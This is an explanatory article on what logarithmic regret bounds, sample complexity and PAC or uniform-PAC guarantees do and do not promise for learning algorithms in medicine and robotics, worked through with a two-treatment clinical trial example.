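# What a logarithmic regret bound guarantees for safe learning in robotics and medicine

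## What regret and sample complexity measure

Regret measures what a learning system loses while it is still learning. An online learner repeatedly chooses actions and improves only by observing the results. Its regret is the difference between the reward expected from the best available way of acting and the reward expected from its own choices over the same period. For some algorithms, this difference has been proven to grow only with the logarithm of the number of decisions, which is very slow. People sometimes cite such a proof as a reason to trust a learner where mistakes can do serious harm.

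The mathematics comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must decide which one to play with each coin. The original motivation was medical, according to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*. In 1933 William Thompson was thinking of clinical trials, where a doctor must choose among several treatments for the same disease each time a new patient arrives. A doctor who always gives the treatment with the best record so far may settle on the wrong one after an unlucky start, but one who keeps testing every treatment will keep giving some patients a worse one. Regret is the total loss from both kinds of mistake.

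### A trial with two treatments

Suppose patients with the same disease arrive one at a time. Treatment A cures 70% of them and treatment B cures 60%. The learner is given neither the cure rates nor the fact that A is better. It picks a treatment for the first patient, records whether the patient recovers, and moves on to the next.

Each patient is one *round*, and the treatment given is the *action* (bandit papers say "arm"). The learner's *policy* is the rule for choosing the next action from the record so far. A policy may involve chance, for example "give A with probability 0.9". The *horizon* T is the number of rounds over which the learner is assessed, here 1,000 patients. A cure counts as a reward of 1 and anything else as 0, so a treatment's average reward is its cure rate. The *gap* of an action is the best average reward minus the action's own, which is 0.10 for B and 0 for A.

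Regret is the sum of the gaps:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t, \qquad \Delta_t = \mu^* - \mu_{a_t}$$

Here μ* is the average reward of the best action and μ with the subscript a_t is the average reward of the action chosen in round t. Each patient given B adds 0.10 to the sum, while patients given A add nothing. If 300 of the 1,000 patients receive B, the regret is 300 × 0.10 = 30, which means 30 fewer expected cures than if every patient had received A.

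Regret uses expected cures, calculated from the cure rates, so it leaves out the luck in actual recoveries. If a doctor gave A to all 1,000 patients, the expected number of cures would be 700, but the actual number would typically differ from that by about 14 or 15. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi explain that random swings in the outcomes are of the order of the square root of T, so they would hide a loss that a good algorithm can keep to the order of log T.

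Chance also affects the learner's choices. If the first few patients on B happen to recover, the learner will stay with B for longer, so the same algorithm might give B to 80 patients in one run of the trial and to 600 in another. *Expected regret* is the average regret over all possible runs, weighted by their probability. If the average number of patients on B is 300, the expected regret is 30 cures. (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this quantity "pseudo-regret" and keep "expected regret" for a stricter one; *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Sukenik and Merlis, 2026) uses "expected regret" as defined here.) The classical logarithmic bounds limit this average, but the regret in a single run can be much higher.

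Doctors running a real trial cannot calculate the regret from its results, because the formula requires the true cure rates, which they do not know. Regret is used in proofs and simulations, and a regret *bound* applies to every problem in a stated class. A doctor who gives A to everyone out of habit has zero regret in the example, but would lose 100 expected cures in every 1,000 patients if the two cure rates were swapped. A useful bound therefore has to hold in both cases, for an algorithm that does not know which one it faces.

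The same arithmetic works for a robot, but researchers usually treat a whole attempt at the task, called an episode, as the round. Each movement a walking robot makes affects the position from which the next one starts, so it makes little sense to score movements singly. The learner picks a policy for the episode, and the gap is the difference in average total reward between the best policy and the one it picked. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) defines regret this way for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions.

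### The comparison policy

Regret is always relative to another way of acting, called the *comparison policy*. In the example, this policy was "give A to everyone". Choosing a different comparison policy changes the regret, but not what happens to the patients.

Suppose that a blood marker, present in half of the patients, affects how well the treatments work. Treatment A cures 90% of patients without the marker and 50% of those with it, so its average is still 70%. Treatment B cures 40% without the marker and 80% with it, so its average is still 60%. A doctor who tested for the marker and prescribed accordingly would cure 85%. The learner that ignored the marker and gave A to 700 patients and B to 300 has an expected total of 490 + 180 = 670 cures.

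| Comparison policy | Expected cures in 1,000 patients | Regret of the learner |
|---|---|---|
| B for everyone | 600 | −70 |
| A for everyone | 700 | 30 |
| Treatment chosen by the marker | 850 | 180 |

A learner could reduce its regret against "A for everyone" to zero and still cure 150 fewer patients per thousand than it would have by using a simple blood test. A learner with low regret still provides poor care if the policies it is compared with are poor or if its set of treatments leaves out the best drug.

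The obvious remedy is to compare the learner with a richer set of policies. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi devote a chapter to this approach, called contextual bandits, in which the learner sees some information about each case before it acts. A richer set gives the learner more to learn, which makes the regret bound larger. For one standard algorithm, which assumes nothing about how the outcomes arise, they give a bound of order √(T K ln N), where K is the number of actions and N the number of policies in the set. Going from 2 policies to 1,000 makes that bound about three times as large. A small regret bound may therefore be due to an easy comparison rather than a good algorithm.

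Hospitals sometimes want to compare a learning algorithm with current practice rather than with the best possible practice. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) defines a requirement called baseline safety, under which regret against a trusted policy, such as a standard-of-care medical protocol, must stay nearly constant as the number of rounds T grows. An algorithm that meets this requirement does hardly any worse in total than the trusted policy, but it may not approach the best possible one. Conversely, the paper notes that leading methods which adapt well to the gaps can still have regret of order √T against the safe baseline. The meaning of "low regret" in a medical or robotic proposal therefore depends on which policy the learner was compared with.

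### How fast regret grows

A learner that tosses a fair coin for every patient puts half of them on B and loses 0.05 expected cures per patient, or 50 in the first thousand and 50,000 in a million. Its regret is *linear* because it never improves. Regret that grows more slowly than linearly is *sublinear*, and the average loss per patient then tends to zero as the trial goes on.

Three kinds of sublinear growth are common. With *square-root* regret, quadrupling the number of patients doubles the loss. With *logarithmic* regret, multiplying the number of patients by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the loss. *Constant* regret stays below a fixed total however long the learner runs.

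| T | √T | ln T |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 13.8 |

The square root grows a hundredfold from the first row of the table to the last, while the logarithm grows only threefold. This slower growth is most of the appeal of a logarithmic bound. But the table leaves out the constants that multiply √T and ln T in a real bound, and the constant in a logarithmic bound usually gets larger as the gap gets smaller. If the constant were 100 for the logarithm and 1 for the square root, the logarithmic bound would be weaker even at a million patients (about 1,380 against 1,000).

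Constant regret would be better than logarithmic regret, but it isn't achievable in the two-treatment problem without some prior knowledge of the cure rates. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give a lower bound showing that any algorithm that does reasonably well on every pair of cure rates must have at least logarithmic regret.

The growth rate also affects which patients bear the losses. If a learner's regret were exactly proportional to ln T, half of the loss in a run of a million patients would fall on the first thousand, because ln 1,000 (6.9) is half of ln 1,000,000 (13.8). Regret grows slowly later in the run, but that does not help these early patients.

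### Two meanings of sample complexity

Papers on learning algorithms often report a *sample complexity* alongside the regret or instead of it. The term can refer to two different quantities.

Sample complexity, in one sense, is the number of trials a learner needs before it can make a reliable recommendation. In *Online Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at the University of Washington, Jamieson describes a learner that runs for some number of episodes and then outputs a single policy, which must be within a chosen tolerance of the best one with a chosen probability. The results during the episodes do not count. In the two-treatment example, doctors could give A and B to equal numbers of patients and then recommend whichever cured more. A rough calculation with the normal distribution suggests they would need about 120 patients on each treatment for the recommendation to be right 95 times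 in 100. Giving 120 patients B instead of A means 12 fewer expected cures, which the sample complexity does not include.

Whether that omission is acceptable depends on where the learning happens. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, calls finding a good policy a sensible goal when the learner can practise offline, for instance in a simulator, or has a learning period in which poor performance is acceptable. Training a robot arm in simulation fits that description well, but learning while treating patients mostly does not, so the total reward during learning matters there too.

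The other sense goes back to the same thesis. Here sample complexity is the number of rounds on which the learner is worse than the best policy by more than a tolerance ε:

$$N_\varepsilon = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{1}\{\Delta_t > \varepsilon\}$$

The symbol after the summation sign equals 1 when the gap exceeds ε and 0 otherwise, so the formula counts bad rounds. The sum has no horizon and covers the learner's whole future. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, adopt this definition and consider a learner fast if it acts poorly as few times as possible. They acknowledge that the definition does not limit when the learner acts poorly or how poorly it acts.

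The count depends heavily on the tolerance. With ε = 0.05, every patient on B counts as one bad round, but with ε = 0.15 no patient counts, even if the learner prescribes B forever. When a policy chooses treatments at random, Sukenik and Merlis measure the gap of the policy, not of the treatment it draws. A policy that picks A or B by a fair coin toss has a gap of 0.05. At a tolerance of 0.08, a learner that uses this policy for every patient therefore has a sample complexity of zero, even though half of its patients get the worse treatment. Sukenik and Merlis chose this definition because it allows them to prove stronger guarantees, and they show that expected regret is the same either way. They also warn against confusing this count with the task of identifying a good arm, which belongs to the first sense of sample complexity.

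As long as B is the only inferior treatment and the tolerance is below 0.10, a deterministic learner's regret is a tenth of its count of bad rounds, so the two measures carry the same information. This no longer holds when the gaps differ in size. If a treatment C cures only 20% of patients, giving it to 60 patients loses 30 expected cures, the same as giving B to 300, but the counts of bad rounds are 60 and 300. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (2020) explains that a few large errors lead to low sample complexity and high regret, while many moderate errors do the opposite. *EUBRL* (2025), a paper on how learners should explore, concludes that a low value of one measure does not imply a low value of the other.

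### The claim about high-stakes use

Researchers put forward logarithmic regret with robotics and healthcare in mind. *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), for example, cites the danger of catastrophic mistakes in both fields and characterises fast learning as learning with logarithmic regret. The stronger claim to be tested is that logarithmic regret marks learning fast enough for high-stakes use. A logarithmic rate describes how the loss grows as the horizon gets longer, but whether learning is fast enough is a judgement about a particular hospital or machine. Because the number of patients or attempts is limited, the constant multiplying the logarithm can matter more than the logarithm itself.

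## Reading the rate, the constant and the horizon

A logarithmic regret bound has the form C ln T, plus a remainder that stays small. For the trial of treatments A and B, with cure rates of 70% and 60%, the textbook bound for the UCB1 algorithm has C = 80. At 1,000 patients that comes to about 555 lost cures. A doctor who gave everyone the worse treatment would lose only 100, so the bound is correct but rules nothing out at this horizon. The source of the logarithm explains why the bound is so large and when it becomes useful.

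### The logarithm from a gap

Take a learner that gives A and B to n patients each, and then gives everyone else whichever treatment cured more. Jamieson (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, derives the logarithm from this rule. It can lose cures in two ways. The test puts n patients on B, at a cost of nΔ. If the test then picks the wrong treatment, which happens with some probability δ, every later patient loses Δ as well, and there may be nearly T of them. So

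$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le n\Delta + \delta\, T\Delta$$

With δ fixed at 5%, the last term grows in proportion to T, because a wrong choice lasts longer when the horizon is longer. Setting δ = 1/T reduces the probability of a wrong choice enough to offset this, so the last term stays at Δ, a tenth of a cure.

The random error in a cure rate observed over n patients shrinks like 1/√n, so telling apart two rates that differ by Δ takes roughly 1/Δ² patients. After that, the chance of picking the wrong treatment falls exponentially, and each further batch of a fixed size, also proportional to 1/Δ², divides it by about ten. Reducing that chance to 1/T therefore takes a number of batches proportional to ln T. The test puts about (ln T)/Δ² patients on the worse treatment, up to a constant factor. Each of them adds Δ to the regret, so the total regret is of the order of (ln T)/Δ.

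For A and B, the test needs about 430 patients per treatment under the normal approximation when T is 1,000, 620 when T is 10,000 and 1,020 when T is a million. Each tenfold increase in the horizon adds roughly 200 patients per treatment. Jamieson's version of the test avoids the approximation and covers outcomes that vary more than cures do, but its constant is much larger. It sets n = (8/Δ²) ln(4T), which is about 6,600 patients per treatment for a trial of 1,000.

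### How UCB1 works

The test above requires T to set the error chance and Δ to set the number of patients. A doctor who knew the gap would already know a good deal. UCB1 (the letters stand for "upper confidence bound") needs neither. It works as follows:

1. Give each treatment to one patient.
2. Before each later patient t, compute a score for every treatment i:

$$\text{score}_i = \hat{\mu}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

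3. Give the treatment with the highest score, record the outcome and go back to step 2.

Here μ̂ is the share of patients on treatment i who have been cured so far, and n is the number who have received it. The square root is a bonus for treatments with little data. It shrinks as more patients receive the treatment and grows slowly, through ln t, while the treatment goes unused.

Suppose that after 100 patients, 49 of the 70 on A have recovered and 18 of the 30 on B. Adding the bonus to each recovery rate gives A a score of 0.70 + 0.36 = 1.06 and B a score of 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15, so patient 101 gets B despite its lower recovery rate. Both scores exceed 1, the highest possible recovery rate, so the bonuses are very large at this stage.

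Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove the bound by asking what must be true whenever UCB1 gives a patient B. At least one of these conditions has to hold:

- A has been so unlucky that its score is no higher than its true cure rate, 0.70.
- B has been so lucky that its observed cure rate exceeds 0.60 by more than its bonus.
- B has had fewer than (8 ln T)/Δ² patients.

If none of them holds, B's bonus is at most half the gap, or 0.05. Its score is then at most 0.60 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.70, and A's score is higher. The bonus is wide enough that the bad luck on A and the good luck on B each have a probability of at most 1/t³ in round t. Those probabilities add up to a small number however long the trial lasts, so only the patient count grows with T. Multiplying it by the gap gives

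$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le \frac{8 \ln T}{\Delta} + 2$$

With Δ = 0.10, the regret bound is 80 ln T + 2, which is about 555 for a trial of 1,000 patients. Each patient given B adds 0.10 to the regret, so the bound allows about 5,500 patients on B. That is more than the trial enrols, so the bound doesn't limit how many of them receive B.

### The logarithm from a curved loss

The same rate can arise without any gap, when the learner tunes a continuous setting such as a dose or the strength of a robot's corrections. Settings very close to the best one are almost as good, so there is no smallest gap to detect. Suppose that the loss in a round is c(x − x*)², where x is the chosen setting and x* the best one, and that every round yields a noisy measurement of x* with variance σ². The average of t measurements has variance σ²/t. A learner that uses this average as its next setting therefore loses cσ²/t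 in expectation, and the total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{c\sigma^2}{t} \approx c\sigma^2(\ln T + 0.58)$$

Regret grows only logarithmically because the loss near the minimum of a curved function is proportional to the square of the error in the setting, so a small error adds very little loss. If the loss were proportional to the error itself, it would fall only like 1/√t and the total would grow like √T.

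The constant now depends on the curvature and the noise, so a poor sensor makes it larger. The argument also relies on near-best settings continuing to provide information about x*. If the robot has to make deliberately bad movements in order to learn, they add to the regret, which may then grow faster than logarithmically. Theorems about control often require an initial exploration phase, called the burn-in, before the 1/t rate begins.

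### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

The constant 80 comes from one proof about one algorithm. In 1985 Lai and Robbins established how small the constant can be for any algorithm. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give the result for yes/no outcomes. It covers every algorithm whose expected number of patients on the worse treatment grows more slowly than any power of T, whatever the cure rates. For such an algorithm,

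$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[N_B]}{\ln T} \ge \frac{1}{\mathrm{kl}(0.6,\,0.7)}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(0.6,\,0.7) = 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.0226$$

where N with the subscript B is the number of patients who receive B. The quantity kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much evidence one patient on B supplies, on average, that B cures 60% and not 70%. The 0.4 and 0.3 are the shares of patients who would not recover at those two rates.

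The proof compares two hospitals. The first has the cure rates from the example. In the second, A still cures 70% of patients, but B cures slightly more. The learner can tell the hospitals apart only from the results of patients on B. If it gives up on B after too few patients in the first hospital, it will too often do the same in the second, where B is the best treatment and the mistake lasts for the rest of the trial. To keep that risk near 1/T, the learner must collect ln T units of evidence, and each patient on B provides 0.0226 units. That takes about 44 ln T patients on B, or 306 at T = 1,000, which means 31 lost cures.

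This lower bound is asymptotic. It limits the ratio of N to ln T as T goes to infinity, but does not set a minimum for N at any particular T. At T = 200, the formula gives 235 patients on B, more than the trial contains. For trials of up to about 560 patients, it gives more than half the patients, which is the number who would get B on average if the doctor tossed a coin for each one.

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) prove in *Explore First, Exploit Next* that regret grows almost linearly at first, while the learner has too little data to tell the actions apart and uses them all about equally. A transition follows, and the logarithmic phase begins only once the learner knows the actions' reward distributions with high confidence. They warn that applications may often never reach this phase, especially when there are many actions.

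Garivier and colleagues averaged 500 runs of Thompson sampling, an algorithm that picks each action with the current probability that it is the best, on six actions with success rates from 0.5% to 5%. Regret rose almost linearly at first and stayed far below the Lai–Robbins curve unless the number of rounds T was extremely large. For these rates, the Lai–Robbins formula gives about 16 ln T, or 112 lost successes in a thousand rounds, while choosing at random would lose only 27. Garivier and colleagues find that the formula omits a correction of order −ln(ln T), which shrinks so slowly relative to ln T that ln(ln T) is still about a fifth of ln T at a million rounds.

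### When the bound becomes informative

The table sets several numbers side by side for the two treatments, all in expected cures lost.

| T | Everyone on B | UCB1 bound | UCB1, average luck | Lai–Robbins formula | Exp3 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 370 | 4 | 20 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 555 | 25 | 31 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 739 | 88 | 41 | 167 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,107 | 249 | 61 | 1,665 |

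The "average luck" column is a rough calculation of what UCB1 would lose if the observed cure rates always matched the true ones. The last column is for an algorithm discussed below.

No learner can lose more than 0.10 cures per patient, so a bound above 0.10 × T adds no information. The UCB1 bound drops below 0.10 × T only at about 7,100 patients. UCB1 can still be a good choice for a smaller trial, because the proof is loose and at 1,000 patients the bound is more than twenty times the rough estimate of the actual loss. But the support for choosing it at that size has to come from simulations or experience rather than from the theorem.

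Better proofs and small changes to the algorithm greatly reduce the constant. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report a later analysis by Garivier and Cappé of versions of UCB1 with a narrower bonus. For a gap of 0.10, the constant falls from 80 to about 5. The KL-UCB algorithm, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compute its scores, gets as close as desired to the Lai–Robbins value of 4.4, apart from a remainder that doesn't grow with T. So when two papers report different constants, part of the difference may come from the proofs rather than from how the algorithms would treat patients.

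All of these numbers assume a gap of 0.10, which the hospital doesn't know. If B cured 65% of patients, the Lai–Robbins formula would give 173 ln T patients on B instead of 44 ln T, and the UCB1 bound would be worthless until about 33,000 patients. Instance-dependent bounds are hard to use in practice because their constants depend on the gap, which the trial is supposed to find out. A planner can still evaluate the bound for the smallest difference that would matter to patients. A smaller gap makes the bound larger, but it also limits how many cures the trial can lose. With a gap of 0.001, a trial of 1,000 patients can lose at most one cure whatever the learner does.

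Some logarithmic bounds hold only if the designer supplies a number d below the smallest gap. The ε-greedy rule gives the treatment with the best record most of the time and a random one otherwise. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a version for K treatments in which the probability of a random choice in round t is proportional to K/(d²t). Its regret over T rounds is of order (K ln T)/d². The rule performs well when d is close to the smallest gap, but its performance deteriorates quickly as d moves away from it.

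### Bounds that need no gap

Exp3 is a randomised algorithm that gradually shifts probability towards actions with lower estimated losses. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that with K actions it has a regret bound of √(2TK ln K), when the designer knows T in advance. This worst-case bound holds for every pair of cure rates and does not depend on the gap between them.

With two treatments, the Exp3 bound drops below the trivial bound at about 280 patients, compared with 7,100 for UCB1, and it stays below the UCB1 bound until about 383,000 patients. Exp3 therefore has the stronger guarantee over the whole range of ordinary clinical trials, even though its rate looks slower. If T is unknown, the constant in the Exp3 bound rises by a factor of √2, but the bound is still smaller than UCB1's in trials of a few thousand patients.

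For rewards between 0 and 1, Garivier and colleagues restate a known lower bound of (1/20)√(KT) on worst-case regret once T is at least K. With two treatments and a million patients, every algorithm therefore has an expected loss of at least about 71 cures for some pair of cure rates. This is consistent with logarithmic regret, which a good algorithm achieves when the cure rates stay fixed as T grows. Regret is of order √T when T is fixed first and the most difficult cure rates for that T are then chosen. Jamieson puts the most difficult case at a gap between cure rates of around 1/√T, which is 0.03 for a trial of 1,000 patients. Smaller gaps cause little loss per patient, and larger ones can be detected quickly.

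A single algorithm can have both a logarithmic bound and a worst-case bound. The MOSS algorithm has regret at most a constant times the smaller of √(TK) and (K/Δ) ln(TΔ²/K), where Δ is the smallest gap. Jamieson's notes also list a 2018 algorithm by Lattimore that combines the best possible asymptotic constant with a square-root bound. If a proposal for a short trial cites only the logarithmic bound, it is worth asking for the worst-case one as well.

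### Who bears the loss

If the loss in round t is exactly 1/t, as in the curved case, the total over a million rounds is about 14.4. Half of it falls in about the first 750 rounds and a fifth in the first ten. The last half million rounds account for about 5%. If regret were proportional to √T, accumulating half of the loss would take 250,000 rounds.

In the two-treatment trial, the expected loss per patient is at most 0.10 of a cure, so the early loss is spread over more patients. In the average-luck calculation, UCB1 gives B to 39 of the first 100 patients and to 249 of the first 1,000. After the ten-thousandth patient, about one in 600 gets B.

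### Constant regret

Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013), in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, show that a learner with the right prior knowledge can achieve constant regret, which removes the horizon from the bound. Suppose a doctor knows that one treatment cures 70% of patients and the other 60%, but not which is which. She tries each once. From then on, if the treatment with the better record has a cure rate above 65%, midway between the two known rates, she gives it to the next patient. Otherwise she gives one treatment to the next patient and the other to the patient after that.

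The chance that B's record is still above 65% falls exponentially with the number of patients on B, and so does the chance that A's record is below 65%. Both sets of probabilities have finite sums, so the total regret is at most Δ + 16/Δ, or about 160 cures, however long the trial runs. Yes/no outcomes vary less than the theorem allows for, and for them the same proof gives about 40. The logarithm disappears because once A's record has settled near 70%, the doctor knows that no better treatment exists and never has to go back to B to check whether it was merely unlucky.

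She needs to know both the best cure rate and the gap. If she knew only that the gap was 10 percentage points, a 70% record on A would be consistent with B curing 60% or 80%, and she could find out which only by treating more patients with B. Bubeck and colleagues prove that when only the gap is known, regret grows at least as fast as ln(TΔ²)/Δ. When only the best cure rate is known, constant regret is still possible, but the constant can no longer be of order 1/Δ for all gaps.

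Mistakes in this prior knowledge can greatly increase the regret. If the doctor cautiously uses a value ε below the true gap, the regret is of order Δ/ε², so entering 0.01 instead of 0.10 makes it a hundred times larger. A wrong value for the best cure rate can be worse. Suppose the patients are sicker than expected and the treatments cure only 60% and 50%. Neither treatment's observed cure rate then settles above 65%, so the doctor keeps alternating between them forever and the regret grows linearly.

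Constant regret can also come from the structure of the problem. Papini, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Linear MDPs*, study learners that predict rewards from numerical features of the situation and the action, using weights they have to learn. Their condition, called UniSOFT, is that the features encountered under the best policy carry information about all the features any policy could encounter.

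For a medical example, suppose drug A has a potency of 0.7 and drug B 0.6, both unknown to the doctor, and the cure rate is the potency times the share of the drug that the patient absorbs. Patients fall into two known groups. The first absorbs all of A and half of B, and the second absorbs half of A and all of B. The best policy gives A to the first group (a cure rate of 0.70, against 0.30 for B) and B to the second (0.60, against 0.35 for A). Under this policy the doctor keeps measuring both potencies, so she never has to prescribe a worse treatment just to learn. In the original trial the best policy is to give A to everyone, so she learns nothing about B and the condition fails.

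Papini and colleagues prove that without this condition, no algorithm with sublinear regret across the whole class of problems can have constant regret. When the condition holds, the regret of an algorithm called LSVI-UCB is of order d³H⁵/Δ, apart from a factor that doesn't depend on T. Here d is the number of features, H is the number of steps in an episode and Δ is the smallest positive gap of a single action. With ten features, ten steps and a gap of 0.1, that expression equals a billion. Each episode can lose at most 10, so a bound of that size would be uninformative for the first 100 million episodes.

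Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Constant Regret in Linear Markov Decision Processes*, start from the expectation that a robot or a self-driving car will master its task after a limited number of mistakes. Their algorithm keeps the same order of regret, d³H⁵/Δ, without the condition on the features, as long as the linear model is very nearly exact. This is compatible with the impossibility result because that result concerns expected regret, while the new bound holds "with probability at least 1 − 4δ" and doesn't limit regret in the remaining runs.

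The two-treatment trial shows what can happen in those runs. The test of 120 patients per treatment, described earlier, picks A about 95 times in 100. If the doctor then gives every later patient the treatment it picked, regret stays at 12 cures when the test picks A, so this rule has constant regret with a probability of about 95%. In the other 5% of runs, every later patient gets B. Averaged over all runs, the regret is 12 cures plus 0.005 for each patient after the 240th, or about 5,000 cures in a million patients, so the rule's expected regret grows linearly with the number of patients.

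Zhang and colleagues make the conversion explicit. Writing C for the part of their bound that depends on neither δ nor T, and omitting smaller factors, the expected regret over T episodes is at most

$$C\ln(1/\delta)\,(1-\delta) + \delta T$$

For a fixed δ, the last term is linear in T. The theorem leaves open whether the algorithm actually loses that much in the uncovered runs. Setting δ = 1/T reduces the last term to 1 and turns ln(1/δ) into ln T, so the logarithm of T reappears through the same trade-off as in the simple test of A and B. Greater confidence increases the bound even when the horizon is left out of the formula. If a hospital wanted δ to be one in a million, its bound would include a factor of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, the same factor that a logarithmic bound has for a million patients.

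## Turning a regret bound into a count of mistakes or samples

A regret bound limits the total loss, but a hospital or a robot operator may care more about how many decisions will be seriously wrong. A simple inequality connects the two. Each round with a gap above ε adds more than ε to the regret, and no round subtracts anything, so

$$N_\varepsilon(T) \le \frac{R_T}{\varepsilon}$$

where the left side is the number of rounds up to T with a gap above ε. Averaging over all possible runs gives the same relation between the expected count and the expected regret.

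A regret bound cannot distinguish many small losses from fewer disastrous ones. A regret of 40 could come from 400 rounds with a gap of 0.1 or from 40 rounds with a gap of 1. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a gap of 1 is the largest possible, and it means giving a useless treatment to a patient whom another treatment would certainly have cured.

The permitted number of serious mistakes also grows with the horizon. Under a regret bound of 10 ln T, the inequality allows a gap above 0.5 in up to 138 of the first thousand rounds and up to 276 of the first million.

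It is worth checking the proof of a regret bound for a separate limit on each harmful action, because this is sometimes tighter than the limit implied by the total bound. Suppose the trial of A (which cures 70% of patients) and B (60%) also includes treatment C, which cures only 20%. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) shows that the UCB1 algorithm assigns an expected number of at most (8 ln T)/Δ² + 2 patients to each inferior treatment. For C, whose gap Δ is 0.5, the limit is 223 patients in a trial of 1,000. Dividing the total regret bound, about 96 ln T for the three treatments, by the same gap gives a limit of 1,326 patients, which is more than the trial enrols.

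### A learner that never stops making mistakes

Suppose a learner gives the worst treatment to patients 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the best treatment to everyone else, and the gap between the two treatments is 1. At most 1.44 ln T + 1 of the first T patients get the worst treatment, so the regret is logarithmic with a very small constant. The learner gives the worst treatment to 20 of the first million patients, then to patient 1,048,576, and continues to do so at every later power of 2.

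This learner is artificial, since it has to know which treatment is worst. But a programmer could modify UCB1 to prescribe C to patients 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, regardless of earlier results. The change would add less than 1.44 ln T + 1 to the regret, so the modified algorithm would still have a logarithmic bound for every set of cure rates. A logarithmic regret bound alone therefore does not rule out this behaviour.

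Dann and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen under any regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly. Their learner plays the best policy until the bound has risen by the size of one more mistake, and then makes that mistake. Under a bound of ln ln T, it would make mistakes of size 1 on patient 16, patient 1,619 and a patient somewhere beyond number 528 million. Faster-growing bounds allow many more. *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2021) describes a learner that errs by 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Its regret is at most √T, yet it makes 1,000 such mistakes in a million rounds.

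With constant regret, mistakes larger than a fixed ε eventually stop. If total regret never exceeds R, at most R/ε rounds can have a gap above ε.

### PAC and uniform-PAC guarantees

A PAC guarantee limits the number of mistakes directly. For a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, both chosen in advance, it has the form

$$\Pr\left(N_\varepsilon > F(1/\varepsilon,\ \ln(1/\delta))\right) \le \delta$$

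Here the count covers all rounds, not just the first T. The limit F must be polynomial in all its arguments, which may also include the size of the problem but not the horizon T. The learner that errs on the doubling rounds has no PAC guarantee at any tolerance below 1, because its count is infinite.

A PAC guarantee does not limit the number of mistakes smaller than the tolerance. According to Dann and colleagues, many algorithms designed for PAC guarantees can keep making these mistakes forever, because they stop learning once they find a policy within the tolerance.

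Dann and colleagues proposed the uniform-PAC guarantee to remove this weakness:

$$\Pr\left(\text{there is an } \varepsilon > 0 \text{ with } N_\varepsilon > F(1/\varepsilon,\ \ln(1/\delta))\right) \le \delta$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, the limit now holds at every tolerance in the same run. The learner's gap cannot stay at 0.10, because that would eventually break the limit at a tolerance of 0.09. The gap must tend to zero, which neither a regret bound nor an ordinary PAC guarantee ensures.

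A uniform-PAC guarantee also implies a regret bound, because regret is the sum of the mistake counts over all tolerances:

$$R_T = \int_0^{\Delta_{\max}} N_\varepsilon(T)\, d\varepsilon$$

Suppose 300 patients receive B and 60 receive C. The count is 360 at tolerances below 0.10 and 60 from 0.10 up to 0.50. The integral is 0.10 × 360 + 0.40 × 60 = 60 lost cures, which matches the total from adding the 30 lost with B to the 30 lost with C.

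If F has the common form c/ε², the count at each tolerance is at most the smaller of T and c/ε², and the integral is at most 2√(cT). With c = 1, that bound is 2,000 over a million rounds. An ordinary PAC guarantee with the same F gives a much weaker regret bound, because the learner may lose 1 in each of the first 1/ε² rounds and then ε in every later round. Even with the best ε for a million rounds, about 0.013, the regret can reach about 18,800. Dann and colleagues show that this conversion cannot do better than order T^(2/3), and that it works only for a horizon matched to ε. If the learner continues with the same ε, its regret can grow linearly.

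In the trial of A and B, a uniform-PAC guarantee is even stronger than the √T bound suggests. The only nonzero gap is 0.10, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of patients who ever receive B is at most the value of F at a tolerance just below 0.10. Total regret is then bounded by a constant that does not depend on T.

### Why low expected regret rules out a finite count

Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee, for every pair of cure rates, both sublinear expected regret at every horizon and a finite PAC bound at small tolerances.

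Like the proof of the Lai–Robbins bound, the argument compares two hospitals. Treatment A cures 70% of patients in both, while B cures 60% in the first and 80% in the second. Suppose that in the first hospital the learner has some probability β of giving B to at most N patients in total, however long it runs. The same records could arise in the second hospital, where each cure on B is more likely and each failure is half as likely (20% against 40%). A record with at most N patients on B is therefore at most 2^N times less likely in the second hospital than in the first.

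The learner therefore also abandons B with probability at least β/2^N in the second hospital, where B is the better treatment. Each later patient's chance of a cure is then 0.10 lower, and the expected regret grows linearly. A learner can avoid this only by never abandoning B in the first hospital, so it makes infinitely many mistakes there.

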